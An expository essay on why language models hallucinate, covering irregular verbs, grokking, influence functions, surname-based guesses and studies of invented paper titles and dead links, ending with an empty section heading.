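Irregular verbs are arbitrary facts, or close to it, since a learner who knows only "go" cannot work out "went". In a set of 1,600 English verbs that Baayen describes, the 146 irregular ones occurred 1,793,949 times, an average of about 12,300 each, and the 1,454 regular ones occurred 732,552 times, or about 500 each. Baayen notes that high frequency protects irregular forms from becoming regular. Frequent exposure helps a learner with these verbs, as it does with Einstein's birthday, but a rule also covers words that appear once or never.

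A larger test supports the measure but not the usual explanation for it. Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, studied 133 prefixes and suffixes in a copy of Wikipedia with 1.24 billion words. They drew random samples of the text, the smallest with about 3 million words, and used the words that occurred only once in each sample to predict how many very rare words (2 to 11 occurrences) each affix had in the full corpus. There were 129,714 such words, including "garlic-like" and "non-threat". Even the smallest samples predicted the numbers well. Words that occurred more than 600 times in the full corpus were poor predictors, with a predicted R² (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) of 0.4 or less, compared with more than 0.85 for the best sets of rare words.

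The ratio and the singleton rate are usually justified in the same way, by assuming that each word has a constant probability of occurring, so that the corpus behaves like independent draws. Pierrehumbert and Granell found this implausible for many of the rare words on which the prediction depends. Technical terms such as "piquette" or "interaural" occur many times in a few specialised articles and hardly anywhere else. Both hallucination theorems assume independent training examples, so if facts cluster in the same way, the singleton rate may estimate the missing mass less accurately than the formulas imply.

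Their data also include place names, which show that a word can follow a rule while its use depends on an arbitrary fact. The suffix -ville is 17 times as productive as -shire in proper names. A model that has learned this could produce a well-formed new name in -ville, but the rule does not determine whether a town of that name exists.

### Networks that memorise first

Experiments are needed to show whether training by small steps finds a rule. The simplest experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 97 numbers, 96 + 3 is 2. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible additions, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

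In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. They gave each number its own symbol, so the network received no digits and no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring numbers. It could learn what the symbols meant only from the equations. No equation appears twice in the table, so by the definition used for corpora the training set has a singleton rate of 100%.

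In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the division table. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for 100,000 steps, then began to rise, and was close to perfect after nearly a million. They named this "grokking", and later researchers often call it delayed generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the ratio of the time taken to generalise to the time taken to fit the training set, which is about 1,000 in this case.

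Once a network has memorised its training set, its training accuracy doesn't show whether it will learn the rule. A table of unrelated entries and a single shared operation both fit the training equations perfectly, but only the operation gives the right answers on other equations. Likewise, training loss can't distinguish the two kinds of learner in the addition example, since both have zero loss on the sums in the corpus.

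Each equation appears only once in the training set, but the network sees it many times during training. Most of the experiments used 512 equations per step, so a million steps amount to about 110,000 passes over the 4,656 equations in the training half. Developers of large language models usually make far fewer passes over their text. But Power and colleagues found that a long delay was typical of training sets close to the smallest size from which a network could learn the rule at all. With more data, the two accuracies rose more or less together.

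Networks took much longer to learn the rule from less data. One of the operations combined two rearrangements of five objects into one, which gives a table of 14,400 equations. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other settings.

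These training sets cover a much larger share of the possible questions than the 0.01% in the addition example, partly because their symbols have no internal structure. Ordinary numbers are made of digits, and column addition involves only 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. The 100 million sums in the example contain 600 million column additions, about three million for each of these 200 cases, so a sum that occurs only once still consists of parts that occur millions of times. A learner can benefit from this only if it treats numbers as digits, and models may instead use rougher methods.

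The network did not learn every operation in the study. On x³ + xy² + y in the same clock arithmetic, Power and colleagues found that it failed to generalise within 100,000 steps at any size of training set, up to 95% of the table. It memorised the equations, and the researchers comment that to such a model "the data is effectively random".

The elimination formula shows that the network had enough data to learn the rule. Written with only x, y, + and ×, the expression has 13 symbols, and an alphabet of 16 symbols gives 2^52 expressions of this length. About 4,100 examples are then enough for an error rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence, and the largest training set had more than 8,900. The answers follow from a short rule, so they are systematic facts by any reasonable definition, but in practice this network could generalize from them no better than from a list of birthdays.

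Researchers have since repeated the main result many times. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it for addition with 97 numbers and half of the table. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) lists reports of the same delay for other tasks, including finding greatest common divisors and classifying images. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) cites work by Gromov, who wrote down exact parameters with which a two-layer network performs modular addition. Trained networks reached similar solutions when they began to generalise, which suggests that they had found a version of the rule.

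The cause of the delay is still in dispute. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that memorising a table takes much larger parameters than representing the rule, and that training needs time to shrink them. All 20 runs with modular multiplication showed the delay. The theory predicts no delay when representing the rule doesn't take smaller parameters than memorising the examples. The paper tests this with sparse parity, in which the network has to report whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. The networks learned this rule no later than they memorised the examples. However, weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run.

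Other proposals involve competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network, or a late change in the way it represents its inputs. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) summarises these proposals and describes an experiment with 960 runs on changes to the architecture that shorten the delay. If the network's design can shorten the delay, the delay depends partly on the learner, not only on the rule or the data.

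### Which documents influence an answer

These networks are tiny, and their training data consist only of equations. For large language models, researchers can't easily separate training data from test questions, because a corpus of trillions of words may well contain the test. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates which pretraining documents made a model's answers more likely, and compares the results for factual questions and simple math problems.

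They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. They chose kinds of reasoning problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time, and factual questions of which it answered half correctly.

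Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how a model's answers would change if a particular document were removed from its training data, because retraining the model without the document would take far too much computation. This statistical method bases its estimate on how the training loss responds to small changes in the parameters. They scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and ranked them for each question.

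If models look up facts but apply rules, the rankings for the two types of question should differ, and they did. A document that strongly influenced one slope problem tended to have a similar influence on slope problems with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and the models relied on a mostly separate set of documents for each. This separation resembles the assumption behind Theorem 2 that the answers to different prompts are independent.

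Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They think the factual figure is lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

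For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents among the 5 million that contained the result of an individual step, but these were not among the 500 most influential. Text that showed how to solve the reasoning problems did rank highly. Documents that gave a method for calculating a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Code and mathematical text were generally far more common among the influential documents for reasoning than in the pretraining data as a whole.

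On average, a single document also had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The total influence varied more between factual questions than between reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely on specific, infrequent documents for facts, so whether a sample of the data includes those documents depends more on chance.

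For the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This is surprising, because one might expect a fact to depend on a handful of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. In support, they note that the answer to a factual question often appeared several times among the top 500 documents.

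The study's main weakness is that 2.5 billion tokens are only a small sample of the pretraining data. The sample may have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning because they are rare, and those documents might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and the correlations mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They also left out the models' later fine-tuning and relied on several approximations, such as treating the attention part of the network as fixed, and they describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

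The study shows that, on problems the models usually get right, their answers depend more on worked methods than on stored results, but it doesn't show that the models follow a general rule for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues say their results don't rule out brittle reasoning, or cases in which a model repeats an answer it has seen often enough. Earlier work they cite found that models do better on problems that resemble frequent ones in the training data. A model that had fully learned the rule would show no such difference.

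## What happens when facts are partly predictable?

Most knowledge is less arbitrary than a birthday but can't be calculated like a sum. Nobody can work out where a stranger was born, for example, but their surname may make some cities much likelier than others. Kalai and Vempala leave facts like this out of their theorem. Their lunch example excludes people who eat the same meal in the same place every day because such habits are "too systematic". They add that predictable eaters would require a prohibitively large r, the limit on how much likelier the most probable unseen statement can be than the average one.

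### Predictable eaters and implied facts

Suppose a corpus reports 200 of Bob's lunches, and every one was soup at the same café. With 100 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, the average unseen statement about a lunch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. The statement that Bob had soup at the café on some unreported day might have a 95% chance of being true, which makes r at least 95,000. At a 1% chance of failure, the penalty in the 2024 bound is then about 285, so the bound gives no information, however many singletons the corpus contains.

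But one Bob among a million people hardly changes how often a model is wrong. The bound fails because the proof limits lucky guesses using the probability of the single most likely unseen statement, as if the model might make that statement every time it says something new. If only a few people are predictable, we can leave them out and apply the bound to everyone else. If many are, Kalai and Vempala expect that models might hallucinate less, because a learning algorithm could learn their habits.

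Facts can also imply one another. If the corpus contains the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at the restaurant Salumeria last Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten at Salumeria. This second statement counts as unseen if the corpus doesn't contain it, although it is certainly true. The missing mass then includes statements that a calibrated model could get right by drawing the implication, which models don't always do. Kalai and Vempala list this as a limitation of their work and don't offer a correction.

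### How often an informed guess is wrong

Neither hallucination paper gives an error rate for such cases, but a short calculation does. Suppose the training data never answer a question, but they leave probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on over the possible answers. A model that samples from these probabilities gives answer i with probability qᵢ, and that answer is correct with probability qᵢ. It is therefore right with probability Σqᵢ², and

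error rate = 1 − Σqᵢ²

The error rate is 1 − Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of answer i. For 365 equally likely dates, it is 364/365, or about 0.997. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, Σqᵢ² is 0.81 + 0.001 = 0.811, and the error rate is 0.189.

In the second case, a model that always gave the most likely answer would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would be miscalibrated. Each question has ten wrong answers, so the threshold in the definition of δ is 1/10, and only the most likely answers exceed it. The model gives these answers a total probability of 1. Their total probability in the source is 0.9, because the source states the true answer and the most likely answer is true nine times out of ten. δ is the difference, 0.1. For the model that samples, both totals are 0.9 and δ is zero.

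| Probabilities of the answers | Error rate when sampling (δ = 0) | Error rate when always giving the likeliest answer (δ is the same number) |
|---|---|---|
| 365 equal | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 91 equal | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| One at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.5 |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.1 |
| One at 1 | 0 | 0 |

Giving up calibration doesn't reduce errors on birthdays unless the model declines to answer, because no date is a better guess than another. It helps most when one answer is likely but not certain. If the most likely answer has probability q, sampling an answer is wrong at most 1 + q times as often as always choosing the most likely one, so giving up calibration can at most halve the error rate.

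In the second row, the corpus gives everyone's season of birth but not the date. This rules out three quarters of the candidates, but a guess is still wrong 98.9% of the time. In the 2024 bound, r rises to about 4. At a 10% chance of failure, the penalty grows from 0.08 to 0.33, so the bound is empty for a singleton rate of 20%. The bound can therefore be empty even when the error rate is almost as high as for facts with no clues.

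When the clues are strong, the singleton rate greatly overestimates the error rate. Suppose 20% of the questions concern facts missing from the data, and for each of these the evidence gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. A model that has memorised the other 80% and samples the rest from these probabilities is wrong 0.2 × 0.189 = 3.8% of the time, about a fifth of the singleton rate.

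The general inequality in the 2025 paper still holds here because it doesn't require arbitrary facts, but it subtracts a term that is large when there are few wrong answers. For the questions with ten wrong answers, the sampling model has a validity classification error of 5.5%, so the inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 2 × 5.5% − 10% = 1%. If the remaining probability of 0.1 is spread over a thousand wrong answers instead of ten, the guaranteed minimum is 9.9% and the actual error rate is 19%.

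### Innovation as a substitute for calibration

Das and Srivastava ask which property of a model makes hallucination unavoidable, and whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They identify the property as innovation. A model's innovation rate is the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A developer can estimate this rate by generating statements and searching the training data for them, without knowing which are true.

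A calibrated model gives some probability to every true statement, so it innovates whenever any fact is missing from the data. An uncalibrated model can also innovate, and if it does, it will very probably hallucinate under sparsity and regular facts. In this framework, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is to repeat only the corpus.

Das and Srivastava extend their results to r-regular facts. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

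hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − rK/(γ|U|))

Each unseen statement has at most an rK/|U| chance of being true, so on average at most that share of the model's innovations is true. As in the 2024 proof, Markov's inequality then gives a bound that holds with high probability.

A weaker bound also holds with higher confidence. The hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1, with a probability of at least 1 − rK/|U|. If no unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the model's innovations, the K true statements get at most K/(K + 1) of them, and the rest are false. If one unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1), that statement is probably false.

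Both guarantees weaken as r grows. The table shows them for lunches for 1,000 people on 365 dates, with the same dishes and restaurants as before, so K is 365,000 and K/|U| is about 1 in 100,000.

| r | Share of innovations that must be false, at a 1% chance of failure | Probability that the weaker bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 99% |
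| 10,000 | no guarantee | 90% |
| 95,000 (Bob) | no guarantee | 5% |

The weaker bound still holds when facts are somewhat more predictable, but it guarantees only that at least about one in 365,000 of the model's innovations is false. It shows that some hallucination exists but gives almost no information about how much.

In their title, Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. Every model that hallucinates also innovates, but a model can innovate without hallucinating. If r = 1, it needs luck to do so. A model that memorises a corpus of birthdays and adds one guessed date for one new person has a 1 in 365 chance of adding a true statement. If r is large, it doesn't need luck, since a guess about Bob's lunch is right 95% of the time. A model that has learned to add innovates whenever it produces a new sum, and it is never wrong. "Almost" is accurate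 for arbitrary facts, but not for facts that the data help to predict.

Das and Srivastava tested the connection on n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few words before it. They trained some on invented personal records with seven fields, such as name, birthplace and employer. Every new record that these models produced was false, so the rate of new records equaled the rate of false ones, which Das and Srivastava say one might have expected.

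Das and Srivastava also trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews. A new review can be valid, so a human and four language models judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely tracked the innovation rate. But this may be specific to n-gram models, because a better model could write new reviews that pass. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

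### Regular endings and irregular verbs

Grammar mixes rules, like the one that forms "jumped" from "jump", with facts that a learner has to memorise, like "went". In German, the words for spoon, fork and knife are masculine (*der Löffel*), feminine (*die Gabel*) and neuter (*das Messer*), and nothing about the objects explains why. But some genders follow rules, such as that nouns with the suffix *-ung* are feminine and those with the suffix *-chen* are neuter.

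The singleton bound is uninformative about noun genders, even those that follow no rule, because it requires many possible wrong answers as well as no pattern. In a language with three genders, each noun has only two wrong ones, so the term 2/min|E_c| in the 2025 bound equals 1 and the lower bound can't rise above zero. A learner that guesses evenly among the three genders for an unseen noun is still wrong two thirds of the time.

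Irregular verbs avoid the bound for a different reason. They are few but occur very often, so a learner that knew only the regular rule would fail on many of the verbs in running text. But a verb missing from a large corpus is very probably regular, so the rule is a good guess for the verbs the learner hasn't seen.

Linguists and cognitive scientists have long debated whether the past tense requires separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions, or whether one system can learn both. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this question in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers labeled +1 or −1. For a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, a fixed rule determines the label from a weighted sum of the numbers. The other labels are random,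 and the learner isn't told which ones.

They then score the learner on two tasks: applying the rule to new examples and recalling the random labels of old ones. Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so a learner that knew only the rule would get the other half wrong. The need to recall these labels distinguishes this problem from the usual study of noisy data, where only the rule matters and random labels are just noise.

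The learners that Farné and colleagues analyse include kernel methods, which classify a new input by its weighted similarity to the training examples. With enough capacity, these methods can reproduce every training label and still learn something of the rule. But a penalty on complexity, which often improves accuracy on new examples, makes the learner forget exceptions. For one standard method, they find that many kernels can reach the best accuracy on the rule, but far fewer can do so while recalling every random label. In an image experiment, deeper networks that learned their own representation of the data largely reduced this conflict.

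This model concerns exceptions that the learner has seen. Its new examples always follow the rule, so it doesn't measure what happens when a learner applies the rule to an exception missing from its data, as a child does when saying "goed".

### Guesses from names

The clues to personal facts are weaker than the clues to grammar, but models still use them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. The paper examines 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts, all of which an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly. For 510 of them, the answer probably rested on a shallow cue, such as a name, or a word that appears in both the question and the answer.

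Saynova and colleagues also asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people, about whom the models can't have memorised anything. The models still gave thousands of confident answers. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the same question. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistent without giving the answer a high probability. All three models are also now old.

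Such guesses raise accuracy in populations where the cue works. If a surname indicates the right birthplace for 90% of people, a model that follows it will be right for nine in ten people it has never read about, whereas a model that ignores it will almost always be wrong. The model that follows the cue gives the other tenth the same answer with the same confidence, so its behaviour doesn't show which people it is wrong about.

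Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this by controlling the strength of the cue. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0.9, this is close to the example where one answer has probability 0.9, so sampling would be wrong for about 19% of new people from the same population.

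They then tested whether standard methods could tell if an answer was about someone in the training data. These methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output probabilities or internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The models also gave the answer suggested by the surname more often as ρ rose.

Fine-tuning the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as surname links grew stronger. The models declined less often when asked about unknown people, and they answered fewer questions correctly about known people, almost entirely because they declined too often. So they had become worse at telling the two groups apart. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

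The detection test shows that you can't tell from a model's confidence whether it has learned a fact or inferred it. The results don't show that the models' confidence was misplaced, since an answer that is right 90% of the time deserves a confidence of 90%. But the people in the test did not exist outside it, so any specific answer about them counted as a hallucination, however well it fitted the pattern.

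The same goes for repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. But if a surname cue gave one answer a probability of 0.9, about nine answers in ten would agree, whether or not the surname was misleading.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel methods. In their model, 99% of the labels agree in one region of the data, and labels are random in another. A method that generalises well becomes confident about every new point in the first region, including those with the opposite label. A method that only memorises is easy to check because it has no confidence about points it hasn't seen, but it can't generalise.

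The researchers looked for the same pattern in large models, including GPT-5, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Because they couldn't control the cues in real training data, they measured how often the names and terms in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. The more often these appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when the answer was wrong. One question asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which shares many articles with the term "computer scientist".

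The model made that error even though Wikipedia contains the right answer and the model had probably read it. A strong association can therefore displace an available fact as well as fill in for a missing one. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the synthetic experiments, because overlap on Wikipedia only approximates a misleading cue. It also doesn't test surnames in particular.

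In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced made-up names in factual questions with 50 common personal names for each language. Performance rose for some languages and models and fell for others.

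## Why do models invent paper titles?

A paper's title is partly predictable, because the author's field narrows down the subject. But no rule produces the exact wording, and plausible titles far outnumber real ones. Titles therefore seem to be the kind of arbitrary fact that the 2024 bound covers. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot had made up.

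Kalai and Vempala argue that their bound does not explain invented titles. They suspect that models invent titles because they lack the capacity to store every real one.

### How many titles appear only once

Apart from small corrections, the 2024 bound cannot exceed the singleton rate, so it requires few errors on kinds of fact that usually appear more than once. Many lunches are mentioned only once because nobody has a reason to mention them again. Papers, however, are published to attract readers. Other authors cite them, and even a paper without citations often appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes meant to be complete. If most titles occur several times in the training text, the missing mass is small and a model can be calibrated without inventing any. Kalai and Vempala allow an exception for very recent papers, such as those published within the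 last day.

They give no counts, but a simple model shows how many mentions are needed for the argument to hold. Suppose mentions of a title appear in the corpus independently, with an average of m. The chance that the title never appears is then about e^−m, which is 37% for one expected mention, 5% for three, 0.7% for five and less than 0.005% for ten.

Obscure papers have a limited effect on the bound because the missing mass weights each title by its expected number of mentions. Suppose half of all papers have 20 expected mentions and the other half have one. The corpus will miss about 18% of titles, but these account for only 1.8% of expected mentions. A calibrated model that cites papers in the same proportions as its source would rarely have to invent a title.

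But people who ask for references on a specialised subject don't ask in those proportions. If each paper on the subject has one expected mention, the missing mass for that subject is 37%. Since the bound applies separately to each type of fact, it could be high for one discipline and negligible for scholarship as a whole.

Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which Kalai and Vempala mention as one reason a fact might appear only once in a corpus as large as the web. This should have little effect on a well-cited paper, since reference lists that share its title differ in most other respects. But an uncited paper's entries in different indexes may be nearly identical, and a filter might keep only one of them.

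The exception for new papers is small if it covers only a day. If five million papers appear each year, about 14,000 appear in a day, or 0.014% of 100 million titles. The theorem doesn't apply to papers that appear after the developers have collected the training text, because it assumes a source that doesn't change. The model has no information about those papers' titles.

### Bits per title and bits per parameter

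We can measure in bits how much a model must store to remember a fact. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. A birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A title takes more because it has many words, each of which could have been different. If we assume 100 bits per title, 100 million titles take 10^10 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models could store by training them on random strings. The strings share no pattern, so a model can reduce its training loss only by memorising them. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, which makes 704 bits. The researchers measured what a model had stored by calculating how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the model's help. This saving grew with the training set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

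Morris and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, because training may not find the best parameters. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They cite a lower estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in the same type of experiment with random labels and small transformers.

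At 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 million titles would fill 2.8 billion parameters. At 2 bits they would fill 5 billion, and at 0.8 bits 12.5 billion. Large models have more parameters than this. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the titles would take up less than 0.5% of its capacity.

Titles share a model's limited storage with everything else in the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this model can store about 0.002 bits per training token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports Lu and colleagues' estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

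A model also needs to see its training data many times to fill its capacity. In the experiment with random strings, a model trained on eight million strings saw each one about 256 times, yet it stored only a little over half as much as it did when trained on smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expect that more passes over the data would have brought it closer to the limit. Large models make far fewer passes, so a title's chance of being remembered depends on how often it appears in the training text.

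Storing a 100-bit title saves up to 100 bits of loss each time the title occurs, so a model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by storing the titles that occur most often. The general form of a reference takes much less capacity, because all references share it. A model can therefore learn what references look like, and where they belong, without learning most of them. If a prompt calls for a reference that the model hasn't stored, it can still produce a string of the right form. This argument is informal, and the 2025 paper's formal bound for limited model classes mainly concerns rules that a model cannot represent.

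### References from memory

Both explanations predict more errors for rarely mentioned papers. But if missing titles were the cause, a handful of mentions would be enough to prevent the errors, whereas a shortage of capacity or repetition could cause errors even for papers mentioned far more often.

In a small study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 matched no real paper, and 68 described a real paper with some details wrong. Among the real papers, the similarity between the model's record and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). The midpoint of the fitted curve was at about 90 citations, and records became nearly verbatim at about 1,250.

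A paper with 90 citations appears in about 90 reference lists. Even if the training text contained only one in ten of those lists, it would mention the title nine times on average, and the chance that the title was missing would be about 0.01%. This estimate needs some allowance because Niimi counted citations in October 2025, over a year after the model's knowledge cutoff, so some of the 90 may be too recent to count. Still, missing titles can't explain why accuracy was only halfway up the curve at 90 citations.

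GPT-4.1 reproduced co-authors and journals reliably only for papers with about 1,000 citations or more, but it got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many contexts, but rarely give the other details outside reference lists.

The study is limited to one model and one discipline, and half of the papers had more than 818 citations. Invented papers have no citation count, so the curve shows how the details of real papers degrade, not how often the model invents a paper.

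Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without search access to give references in four fields, then looked up 69,557 of them in three scholarly databases. The share of references without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. By field, it was 26.6% for artificial intelligence, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to how much of each field's literature is online, since structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

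In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models similar requests in 40 areas of computer science. The models produced 375,440 references in total, and between 14% and 95% of each model's references were invalid. Under the study's strict test, a reference counted as invalid if its title differed from the nearest real one by more than about a word or two.

The measured rate of invented references depends heavily on how strictly they are matched to real ones. In Naser's study, 58% of the unmatched references narrowly missed the threshold and were probably real, another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. With a looser threshold, the ten models' rates of unmatched references fell to between 9% and 24%. A nearly correct title suggests that the title was in the model's training text and that the model stored part of it.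 However, some of the looser resemblances may be chance, because there are so many real titles.

Naser's comparison of model sizes also suggests that capacity matters. The larger Llama 4 model had a rate of 33.5%, against 49.4% for the smaller one, and GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11.4%, against 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. But size isn't the only influence on these rates. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, which had a rate of 48.8%.

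In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (2007). All three titles were wrong, and the correct year is 2001. The example illustrates the problem but does not establish its cause.

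Each answer suits a computer scientist who works on learning algorithms, so the models got the predictable part roughly right. But few people cite dissertations, so the title may have been missing from the training text, or the models may have failed to store it. The answers don't show which. Models often disagree like this when they invent titles. Titles given by only one of Naser's ten models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

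### What search changes

A model with web search can copy a reference instead of remembering it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how well this works by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asking for full bibliographic records. Because the models were given the titles, the task tested whether they get the details of a given paper right, not whether they invent titles.

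The models searched for 97% of the papers. They got 83.6% of individual fields, such as the year or the journal, correct and fabricated only 1.8%. Missing fields were the most common error. But only about half of the records were correct in every field, and accuracy still depended on how well known the paper was.

| Papers | Median citations, by discipline | Correct fields | Fully correct records, by model |
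|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 500 to 3,567 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Little-cited, 2015–2025 | 0 to 7 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 0 to 22 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is plausible for popular papers, since GPT-5 skipped the search for 12% of them and still got most fields right. For new papers, search engines are part of the problem. GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although its knowledge cutoff came before both. The researchers attribute this drop to how recently search engines had indexed the papers.

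Systems that search the web also produce false links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten commercial systems and found that 3–13% of their links didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete. More searching didn't reliably lower this rate. The two agents that search in many steps and write long reports had rates of 13.3% and 3.5%, compared with 3.0–8.8% for the simpler systems.

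In a separate test of three models on questions from 32 fields, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures include links to pages that had once existed.

### Well-cited, little-cited and new papers

For well-cited papers, the missing mass is close to zero, so the singleton bound doesn't explain errors in their titles. Models usually reproduce these titles correctly. The remaining errors look like storage failures, and some combine similar records. Niimi gives the example of a 2020 article on generative adversarial networks, which had been cited 19,612 times. GPT-4.1 gave most of the right authors but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, which makes it sound like one of the many surveys on the subject.

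Limited storage is also the better explanation for papers with tens or hundreds of citations, mainly because Niimi's curve rises slowly. For papers with hardly any citations, the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Their titles may be missing from the corpus, or they may occur once or twice, too rarely for the model to retain them. None of these studies counted how often titles appear in the training text, which would test this directly.

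New papers are the clearest case of missing information. More capacity would not help a model cite a paper published after its training text ends. For papers published shortly before then, missing information and limited capacity may both contribute. Naser found that all ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with 74.1% and 55.0% of references unmatched, respectively. Both figures exceed the overall rate of about 42%, so they must describe only some of the prompts.

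### Why a database of the training data would help

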